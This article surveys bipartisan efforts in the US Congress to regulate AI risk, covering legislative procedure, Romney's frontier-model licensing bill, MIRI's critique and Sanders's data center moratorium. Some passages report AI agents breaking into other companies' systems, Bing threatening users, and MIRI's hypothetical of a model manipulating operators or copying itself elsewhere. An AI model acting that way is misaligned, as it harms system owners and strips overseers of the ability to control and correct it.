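# Bipartisan support for regulating AI risk in the United States Congress

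## What counts as bipartisan support, and what must a bill survive to become law?

Bipartisan support for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States Congress means that both Democratic and Republican members back federal laws against the harms of advanced AI. This support became visible in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

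Senators with little else in common have since described AI as a grave danger. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah until January 2025, wanted federal oversight of the most capable models to guard against their use in weapons. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent and a socialist, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most intellectual tasks. (Sanders sits with the Democrats in the Senate, so a bill that only he and Democrats back does not count as bipartisan.)

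Few of these proposals have become law. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three separate Senate efforts in mid-September 2026, shortly after current and former employees of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that the companies' products posed existential risks. One effort came from Sanders and the other two from Republicans, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Josh Hawley of Missouri. None had a date for a vote. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

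Since 2017, members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI, but Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of them by May 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. None of those laws gave the government broad authority over how companies develop or use AI.

AI bills fail partly because most bills on any subject fail. LegiScan's tracking page, *US Congress Legislature*, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress and 275 completed, about one in seventy. A count of failed AI bills is therefore weak evidence that Congress is hostile to regulating AI. It is more useful to ask how far each bill got, who stopped it, and what kind of danger it addressed.

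### The dangers in question

Lawmakers who call AI dangerous often have different dangers in mind, and the support for acting on them differs too.

Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. One attempt to legislate against it was S.B. 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would have required developers of certain very large models to test them before release, and would have let the state attorney general sue over harms such as those weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

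Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. For years this was the most speculative of the dangers and the easiest for politicians to dismiss. By September 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut could cite actual events. In a letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, they pointed to "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas were promoting a bill to make companies build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate.

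Present harms are those people already suffer, such as chatbots that endanger children, lost jobs, fraud with cloned voices, and faked sexual images. Congress has acted on these harms at least once, with the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The law makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. A senator can support that law without taking a position on whether AI might escape human control. Someone can also fear a biological weapon and still think that existing law deals well enough with fraud.

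Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It comes up in nearly every negotiation over AI because states have written most of the country's AI rules, and critics want Congress to replace these differing rules with one national standard. Stanford HAI counted 150 AI-related state laws in 2025 alone.

### Four degrees of support

A politician can support regulation by making a public statement, sponsoring a bill, casting a recorded vote, or helping to enact a law. Each step usually involves more effort or political risk than the one before.

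Public statements don't commit anyone to supporting a rule. A senator who calls AI an existential threat in a speech or interview chooses the wording, doesn't have to say what anyone must stop doing, and can drop the subject the following week. Statements still matter because they show colleagues that the topic is safe to raise.

Sponsoring a bill puts a senator's name on a legal text. Companies can read what it would require of them and object, as can donors, constituents and the White House. Members often recruit cosponsors before introducing a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), they do this to demonstrate a solid base of support. One Republican and one Democrat are enough to make a bill bipartisan in the ordinary sense, but their sponsorship doesn't show what the other 98 senators think. Sponsors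 also know how likely a bill is to advance, so a senator can propose a severe bill with some comfort if it will almost certainly never reach a vote.

A recorded vote forces each member to answer yes or no, often on wording that somebody else negotiated. Opponents can use the answer in the next campaign, and party leaders and the president notice it too. But both chambers settle many questions by voice vote, which leaves no list of names, and the Senate can also act by unanimous consent, where silence counts as agreement. When a bill passes by unanimous consent, we know that no senator chose to object publicly, but not that all 100 supported it.

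Enacting a law is the most demanding form of support, and no senator can do it alone. Supporters have to give up parts of the bill to win votes, use scarce floor time, and usually satisfy a president who has other priorities. Afterwards they answer for the law's effects, including those they did not foresee.

The order is a rule of thumb, since voting for a popular amendment can be less politically risky than sponsoring a bill that angers one's own party leader. The absence of a vote is also hard to interpret, because senators can only vote on what comes to the floor, and most have little say over that.

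### From introduction to signature

Suppose a senator introduces a bill that would make AI developers report dangerous incidents to the government. The Senate sends the bill to the committee that covers its main subject. The committee's chair, who is always a member of the majority party, decides which of the many bills waiting there will get any attention, and most get none.

The chair may hold a hearing, where experts and company executives testify. Hearings are easy to arrange and not binding, and a bill can advance without one. The markup matters more. At this meeting, committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority.

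A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, and many bills never leave it. In the 435-member House of Representatives, majority-party leaders largely control what comes to a vote. They can schedule a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, or they can send it through the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

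Senate leaders have weaker tools. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, but a single objection defeats the request. A senator can also tell the leader privately that they would object, which is known as a hold, and the leader may then never ask. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

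Without unanimous consent, opponents can filibuster the bill. Senate rules set no general limit on debate, so they can delay a vote indefinitely, and a simple majority cannot stop them. To end debate through a process called cloture, sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If three-fifths agree, normally 60 senators, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a contested bill normally needs 60 votes for cloture to reach it. Neither party held 60 seats in the Congresses that sat from 2023 to 2026, so contested AI bills needed votes from both.

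A bill can fail for lack of time even when it has the votes to pass. Opponents can filibuster twice, first against the motion to take up the bill and then against the bill itself, and the Senate may have to go through cloture each time. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that a majority leader facing a threatened filibuster may decide not to call the bill up. In that case, no filibuster or vote takes place, and the public cannot tell from the record who opposed the bill.

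If the Senate passes the bill, the House must pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise the two chambers trade amendments or appoint negotiators to write a compromise, which both chambers must approve.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, it generally becomes law without a signature, though not always if Congress has adjourned. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. That is a much higher threshold than cloture. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position beforehand. This has been a serious obstacle for AI bills. President Donald Trump wrote in a September 2026 post, quoted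 by Solender, that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax.

### Three Congresses

All of this has to happen within two years. Each Congress begins on January 3 after a national election, and unfinished bills die when it adjourns for the last time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* explains. This includes bills that have cleared a committee or passed one chamber. To try again, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill under a new number and gather cosponsors again. If the sponsor has retired or lost an election, a colleague must do it.

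Three Congresses matter for the period since 2023. Republicans began the second with narrow majorities in both chambers, according to a review of its first hundred days by the software firm Quorum. The third had not yet met by December 2026, but Democrats had won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*).

| Congress | Dates | House | Senate | President |
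|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th | January 2023 to January 2025 | Republican | Democratic | Joe Biden, Democrat |
| 119th | January 2025 to January 2027 | Republican | Republican | Donald Trump, Republican (from January 20, 2025) |
| 120th | January 2027 to January 2029 | Democratic | Democratic | Donald Trump, Republican |

Divided control slows legislation. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributes much of that Congress's low output to the split between the parties, and the earlier Congresses with the poorest records had also faced a president of the other party. The 120th will also be divided, but differently, with one party controlling both chambers and the other holding the veto. Single-party control has not guaranteed speed either. Under it, the 119th Congress had completed only 101 of 16,767 measures by June 2026, according to LegiScan.

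### Must-pass bills

A measure can avoid many of these obstacles if it is attached to another bill. Every year Congress has to fund the government, and it also passes a defense authorization act, which sets military policy. Leaders find floor time for these bills because failing to pass them would have serious consequences, so members try to add other measures to them. Axios reported that negotiators produced a stopgap spending bill in December 2024 that ran to nearly 1,550 pages and was full of unrelated legislation.

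Nearly half of the AI laws that the Congressional Research Service counted were provisions inside spending or defense bills. One of these was the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the service considers arguably the most expansive of the AI laws. It set up a White House office and an advisory committee on AI and directed federal research. The act was part of the 2021 defense authorization bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Both chambers overrode the veto. A free-standing bill about AI research would have been very unlikely to win two-thirds of each chamber against the president's wishes.

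A small group of senior members negotiates the final text of a defense bill, and one of them can often get a disputed provision removed without a public vote. Measures that instruct federal agencies, as the 2020 act did, fit into these bills more easily than rules that bind private companies. Support for an AI provision is also harder to judge when the provision passes in a defense bill, because a senator who votes for many hundreds of pages may have wanted the provision, tolerated it, or never read it.

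## What did Mitt Romney propose, and what became of it?

Mitt Romney wanted the federal government to check the most capable AI models for weapons risks before companies released them. He set out the idea with three other senators in April 2024. That December, about two weeks before he left the Senate, he introduced a bill, but no committee took it up.

### The September 2023 hearing

On September 19, 2023, a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats held a hearing on the dangers of AI, quantum computing and bioengineering. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired it, and Romney was the senior Republican. According to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*, he placed himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He mentioned a study in which consultants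 with access to AI mostly produced better work than those without it. He also expected gains in medical research, but said "the frightening side has the edge."

His most vivid example was smallpox, which he had used at an event in Utah the month before, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*. He said senators had heard in a recent briefing that about 100 scientists could duplicate the smallpox pathogen, and that with AI a million people could. These numbers are weak evidence because they came secondhand from a briefer he did not name. But few people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen, which offers some protection, and a model that helped novices do the work would remove some of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told senators in July 2023 that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps that a would-be attacker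 cannot find on Google or in textbooks.

Gregory Allen, a policy researcher who testified at the hearing, pointed to a gap in the law. Regulators restrict access to pathogens on an official list, such as anthrax, but AI could help someone design one that isn't on the list.

Romney doubted that Congress could do much about these threats. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of what they recommended, and that expecting senators to draft a bill on the subject was "just not reasonable." He said that a lot of 76-year-olds like him could barely use their smartphones. As a former businessman, he preferred to put one person in charge of all the threats and let that person hire the experts, and he asked where in the government that person should sit.

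Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, answered that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI in their own fields, as the Department of Transportation does with self-driving cars. But he said that if someone was about to release an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, no part of the government was clearly responsible for dealing with it. Romney and his cosponsors later cited this hearing in their bill as a reason for legislating.

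At the Utah event, Romney had said the only promising idea he had heard was to track the powerful chips that AI needs and limit certain countries' access to them. At the hearing, he listed three more: an international agreement, a dedicated federal agency, and a trial period in which experts would test each new generation of models before its release. He was not sure controlling chips was realistic. His framework seven months later included all four ideas, though the international agreement appeared only as a hope.

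### Schumer's forums and the Thune-Klobuchar bill

Romney also said at the hearing that senators had been getting briefings from "various luminaries" who were further from the details than the day's witnesses. Six days earlier, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York, had hosted Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and OpenAI's Sam Altman at the first of nine "AI Insight Forums." Schumer ran the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. More than 150 people took part over the autumn, including union leaders, academics and civil rights advocates. The forums were open to all senators but closed to the press and the public.

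In May 2024 the four organizers, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap. Its most definite recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. On risk, the group mostly "encouraged" others to act. It encouraged companies to test their systems and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards. It asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. Romney's group had already answered that question in a letter to the same four senators a month earlier. The roadmap was vague partly because the working group had no power to write law. The working group described its purpose as complementing the committees, since AI does not fit within the jurisdiction of any one of them.

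Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, think the Senate lost its chance to regulate AI because the meetings were closed. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open them. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that technology executives got extraordinary access while the public learned little about the proposals or why they were needed. Bipartisan bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed. Schumer instead blamed Senate Republicans, who he said walked away from the negotiations.

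Both could be true, but it is hard to show that secrecy made the difference. The working group published links to participants' written statements, though not a record of the discussions. Committees, including Romney's, also held public hearings on AI during the same months, and those did not lead to a law on catastrophic risk either.

A milder bill got further than the forums did. In November 2023 John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced what became the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. As introduced, it relied mainly on companies to report on their own systems and certify that they met standards, and it did not require a government license before release. Four Republicans and four Democrats, including Thune and Klobuchar, sponsored it. The Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate on December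 18, 2024, near the end of that Congress. The bill was placed on the Senate's calendar and stayed there, according to The Lobby News' tracking page for the act.

Thune became majority leader in January 2025, which gave him far more say over what reaches the floor. He still sounded open to legislation in September 2026. According to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026), he told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead.

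### The April 2024 framework

Romney's proposal began as a letter to Schumer's working group on April 16, 2024. Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, signed it with him. A press release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a framework in September 2023, but it covered more than extreme risks.

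In their U.S. Senate letter (2024), the four senators limited themselves to catastrophic misuse of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that people also worry about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy and jobs, but left those problems to other bills.

Much of the senators' evidence consisted of warnings from officials and scientists about what AI might do in the future. For example, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had testified that a small group working in secret could someday use powerful AI tools to develop a novel threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it for people with no expertise in response to simple requests.

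Their rules would have covered only frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A model had to meet two conditions:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- It was either a general-purpose model that could do many kinds of tasks, or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

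The number came from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers of such models to report to the Commerce Department. Because a model had to meet both conditions, the rules would not have covered an enormous model built only to forecast the weather, or a small model designed for biology, however dangerous its output.

The duties covered each stage from hardware to release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would have to notify the government before training a model, build in safeguards against the four risks during development, and protect the model from leaks and theft. They would also need a license before releasing it, and the licensing evaluation could consider only those four risks.

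Licenses would come in tiers. A developer could publish a low-risk model as open source, for anyone to download, run and alter. The license for a riskier model might allow only vetted customers or limited public use. The distinction matters because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

The senators did not settle who should run the system. They offered four options:

- A new body drawn from several agencies, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks.
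- The Commerce Department, which already contained the government's standards institute and its export-control bureau.
- The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets.
- A new agency, on the ground that frontier models do not fit within any existing agency's field.

### What the December 2024 bill kept and changed

The senators invited comments until May 17, 2024. On December 19 Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with Reed, Moran, King and Hassan as cosponsors. It kept the computing threshold and the narrow focus on weapons, but gave the government less control over release.

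| | Framework (April 2024) | Bill (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or meant for certain sensitive fields | Much the same, if users in the United States can access the model |
| Before training | Developer notifies the government | No notice from the developer; owners of the largest data centers report their locations |
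| Before release | Developer needs a license | Developer tests the model and sends in the results; the government may review and prohibit it |
| Partial release | Possible through tiered licenses | No tiers |
| Overseer | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

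The biggest change was that the bill dropped the license. The framework would have kept a frontier model off the market until an official approved it, while the bill would have let a company go ahead unless an official objected. A staff shortage at the office would therefore have held up every frontier model under the framework but none under the bill. The sponsors' press release, the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, advertised this as a "presumption of approval." That phrase is not in the bill, but it fairly describes the default.

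A Senate-confirmed official with national security experience would have led the new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Agencies including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency would each have lent it at least one employee. In effect, the sponsors combined two of their earlier options by putting the office in the Commerce Department but requiring it to work with other agencies.

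Romney's language changed too. In April he said that AI brought "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large." The December release repeats most of his statement but ends this sentence after "national security." Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress the month before, and Romney said he hoped the bill would start a discussion with the incoming administration. The new title, which promises American dominance, was probably meant for the same audience.

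### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the bill's model threshold, in a data center that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, the capacity at which the bill's reporting duty begins. At full speed, the training run would cross the model threshold after a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Training never runs at full speed, however, and at 40% of that speed the whole run would take 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

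Under the Senate bill, the company would have to report the data center's location and owner to the new office. If the company were foreign and rented the computing power, the cloud provider would have to record the company's name, its true owners and where it would use the service.

While developing the model, the company has to follow the office's standards for red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It also has to meet cybersecurity standards that protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone copying the model would need. It has to report to the office on both its red-teaming and its cybersecurity.

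Before release, the company runs an evaluation that the office designed, which the sponsors called a "take-home test." It measures how much the model adds to a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without a frontier model. The office might, for example, compare how far two groups of non-experts get in planning a cyberattack, one with the model and one without. If both groups do equally badly, the model adds little risk.

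The company sends in its results, and the office decides whether to open a review. The office has 90 days to finish a review and can demand more material. The bill does not expressly require the company to hold back its model until the review ends. It forbids the release of a model that the office has prohibited, and leaves the timing of companies' duties to later regulations. This is a sizable gap, because a company that released its model as open source on day 30 could not take it back on day 90.

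If the office prohibits the model because it would help an amateur make a chemical weapon, the company gets an explanation. It can then add safeguards and ask for a second review, which must also finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. If the company releases the model anyway, those who knowingly did so could go to prison.

The bill applied the test only to deployment, which meant giving people outside the company access to the model. A company that kept the model for its own use would not have to take the test.

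### MIRI's objection

That exemption bears on the most fundamental criticism of Romney's approach, which came from people who wanted him to go further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how humanity could safely manage the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It sent Romney's office *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) on the last day for comments. MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but said it dealt with only half the problem, because the four senators had planned for malicious people using AI but not for loss of control, which can happen even when a model's users mean well.

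MIRI argues that a test just before release might come too late. Developers understand little of what goes on inside their models and can't reliably predict how a model will act in a new situation. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, which Microsoft had not intended. The harm was minor because the chatbot could do little besides talk. A more capable model that acts on its own might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, manipulate its operators, or copy itself to another computer, and it could do so during training or inside the company, before the test takes place.

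It therefore mainly requested tests of what it called model autonomy, both during development and before release. The Senate bill instead barred the office from requiring evaluations for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. MacKenzie described the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment" in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That description overstates the bill, which would not have required developers to test whether they could control their models. However, an evaluation of hacking skills might have caught some models that could attack computers on their own initiative, and the office would have studied unforeseen risks every two years.

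The sponsors do not seem to have answered MIRI publicly. They could reply that the government can't require a test that nobody knows how to design. MIRI itself conceded that testing for autonomy is much harder than testing for misuse. To test for misuse, experts can list the most dangerous actions and see whether a person using the model can carry them out, but to test for autonomy, they have to find the full range of what the model can do. MIRI thought this difficulty was a reason to start the research early. A narrow bill is also easier to pass, and in 2024 many more senators would have recognized the danger of a terrorist with a pathogen than the danger of a model escaping its developer. That argument had weakened by September 2026, when Hawley and Blumenthal were citing actual break-ins by AI agents.

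MIRI had two other complaints that apply to the final bill. One was the lack of outside audits. MIRI argued that "AI labs should not be responsible for grading their own homework," but the bill relied mainly on a test that labs would run themselves. The office could ask for more material, but the bill did not require anyone independent to repeat the test.

MIRI also wanted regulators to be able to change the computing threshold quickly. It estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. After two years, a developer could therefore build the equivalent of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth as many, and stay outside the rules. The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and Congress would then have had to pass another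 law to make them.

### The objection from innovation

Others feared that any such rules would slow American companies. No prominent critic seems to have attacked Romney's bill by name, perhaps because it had so little time and no prospect of a vote, but the general objection is common in both parties. David Sacks, formerly Trump's White House adviser on AI, warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, if it regulated too much (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, argued in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

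If Sacks is right about the lead, a 90-day review is a serious matter, because it equals between a third and a half of that lead. But the office would not have had to review every model, and a company could have kept training its next one while it waited. The delay would have affected research less than it affected sales and everyone who wanted to use the model.

The sponsors had worried about this from the start. The April letter calls the private sector the engine of the American economy and says new rules must not keep new companies out. The computing threshold was meant to help, since a start-up that could not afford 10²⁶ operations would have had no new duties as a developer. Some provisions would also have protected the American lead. The bill would have required developers to guard against the theft of model weights, which would let a foreign government benefit from the research without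 doing it.

These replies are strongest for the first few years. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold, and a rule written for a few very large companies starts to apply to smaller ones. Industry could therefore have thought the threshold too low, even though MIRI thought it would soon be too high. The bill also gave one official wide discretion, because it did not say how much risk counts as "insufficiently mitigated." Companies would have had to trust that the presumption of approval would survive a change of administration.

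### How the bill died

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists the introduction as the only action. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after the introduction, and the bill expired without a vote or a filibuster.

The sponsors must have known the bill would die, because no ordinary bill goes through committee and both chambers in the last two weeks of a Congress. Romney described it as a "starting point for discussion," and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress, as MacKenzie reported. The bill is therefore good evidence that five senators, two of them Republicans, would put their names to criminal penalties and a government veto over new models,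 but little can be inferred from it about how many others would have voted for it.

Romney, the Republican who had done the most to promote the idea, did not run for another term, so one of his four cosponsors would have had to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. The new president, Donald Trump, also revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, and with it the reporting rules that Romney's group had wanted to make permanent.

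### Romney since leaving the Senate

Romney has spoken about AI at least twice since he retired. At a Harvard event, he criticized both parties for not actively leading on AI and social media, and argued that dealing with these technologies would take a stronger Congress, according to Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard, Mitt Romney Warns Against ‘Authoritarian’ Presidential Power*.

Romney was angrier in a post on X on November 24, 2026, quoted in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race, politicians and groups call for regulation*. He complained that the United States had rushed AI along without safeguards in order to stay ahead of China, while selling China the chips it would need to get ahead. "Smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse," he wrote. In 2023, the only idea he thought promising was limiting other countries' access to those chips.

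Romney's successor, the Republican John Curtis, has taken up part of his cause. In September 2026, Curtis asked congressional leaders to schedule prompt hearings with AI executives, a request KSL covered in *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026).

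## What does Bernie Sanders want, and how did he get there?

Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and to halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules for it. In October 2025 he was warning mainly about lost jobs. By December 2026 he had introduced two bills to slow the industry, neither with a Republican sponsor, and was telling the Senate that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Throughout, he has distrusted the billionaires behind the technology, whom he calls "oligarchs."

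### Jobs first

In October 2025, Sanders, the senior minority-party member of the Senate's labor and health committee, released a report on AI and work. He summarized it in a Senate speech four months later (Congressional Record, 2026). He said AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade, including 47% of truck drivers' jobs and 89% of fast-food workers'. These are estimates of what machines might be able to do, not of how many employers would dismiss people. As evidence of harm already under way, he cited a Stanford paper that found a 16% relative decline in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service.

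Sanders was already thinking about superintelligence too. In his Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he described his committee's work and "a very real fear" that a super-intelligent AI could take control of the planet from humans. In the copy kept by Capitol Releases, he recalled HAL, the computer that rebels against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans.

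Sanders made the same arguments, in much the same proportions, in a speech on February 25, 2026. He spent most of it on the economy. He named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel as the people pushing AI forward, and said they were doing it to increase their own wealth and power. He mentioned in his opening remarks that people could lose control of AI, but returned to that danger only after discussing jobs and the teenagers who use chatbots as companions. He relied on what experts had told him, and mentioned that he had failed physics in college. He gave little evidence of his own, saying that AI can lie, cheat and blackmail, and that its makers don't fully understand how it reaches decisions.

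In the speech, Sanders promised a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centers. He also said "we should not be racing with China or anyone else" if winning meant being first to eliminate millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet.

### The data center moratorium

Companies need very large data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run frontier models. Congress could slow the whole industry by stopping their construction, without having to decide which models were dangerous. At a California event that February with Ro Khanna, a House Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, Sanders had called for a moratorium to "slow down the revolution," according to *‘Slow this thing down’*, an article on his Senate website.

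He announced the bill on March 25 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. In the press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she cited mostly present harms, including surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills. Sanders again objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy and humanity.

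The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would have stopped companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covered any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase the draft does not define. It also covered any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, if its equipment has either very high power per rack or liquid cooling. A site that large with liquid cooling would have counted even if it never ran an AI model.

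The moratorium had no end date. It would have lasted until Congress passed one or more further laws and expressly ended it. Those laws had to ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and government policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise household electricity bills or worsen climate change.
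- Local communities can reject a data center, and no government subsidizes one.
- Data centers create union jobs at prevailing wages.

Congressional inaction, which normally helps a bill's opponents, would have kept the moratorium in place. Forty-one senators could have prolonged it by filibustering the replacement law, or a president by vetoing it. The conditions for lifting it also made the bill hard for Republicans to support. A conservative who worried only about AI escaping human control would have had to accept Sanders's views on unions, climate and wealth before construction could resume.

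The draft addressed foreign competition through export controls. From the day it became law, it would have barred American firms from selling chips or computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws like those on Sanders's list, so this would have been close to a worldwide ban on these exports, covering allies as well as China.

Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4214, in the Senate on the day he announced it. It went to the Commerce Committee, and Congress Docket, a bill tracker, lists no action after that. The draft names Sanders as its only Senate sponsor, and no Republican joined him and Ocasio-Cortez in announcing it. The moratorium reached the second of the four degrees of support, a sponsored bill, with backing from only one side.

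### Spring and summer 2026

By the end of April, Sanders was also calling for the United States to collaborate with China on AI safety (Curi 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). This followed from what he had said in February. If the race can only end badly for both countries, each has a reason to stop, and an agreement lets each check that the other has stopped.

Sanders has also kept making his older arguments. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* describes a 2026 press conference where he and the heads of several large unions asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. In June Sanders introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from it. The fund is slightly at odds with the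 moratorium, because the public's shares would presumably be worth more if the companies kept growing.

In a Vermont newspaper piece asking readers for their views on AI, Sanders wrote that the owners of the big AI companies "cannot be allowed to play God." He argued that in a democracy, all Americans should decide which parts of the technology to keep and which to discard.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Sanders, who had mostly repeated experts' predictions until then, could now cite these incidents.

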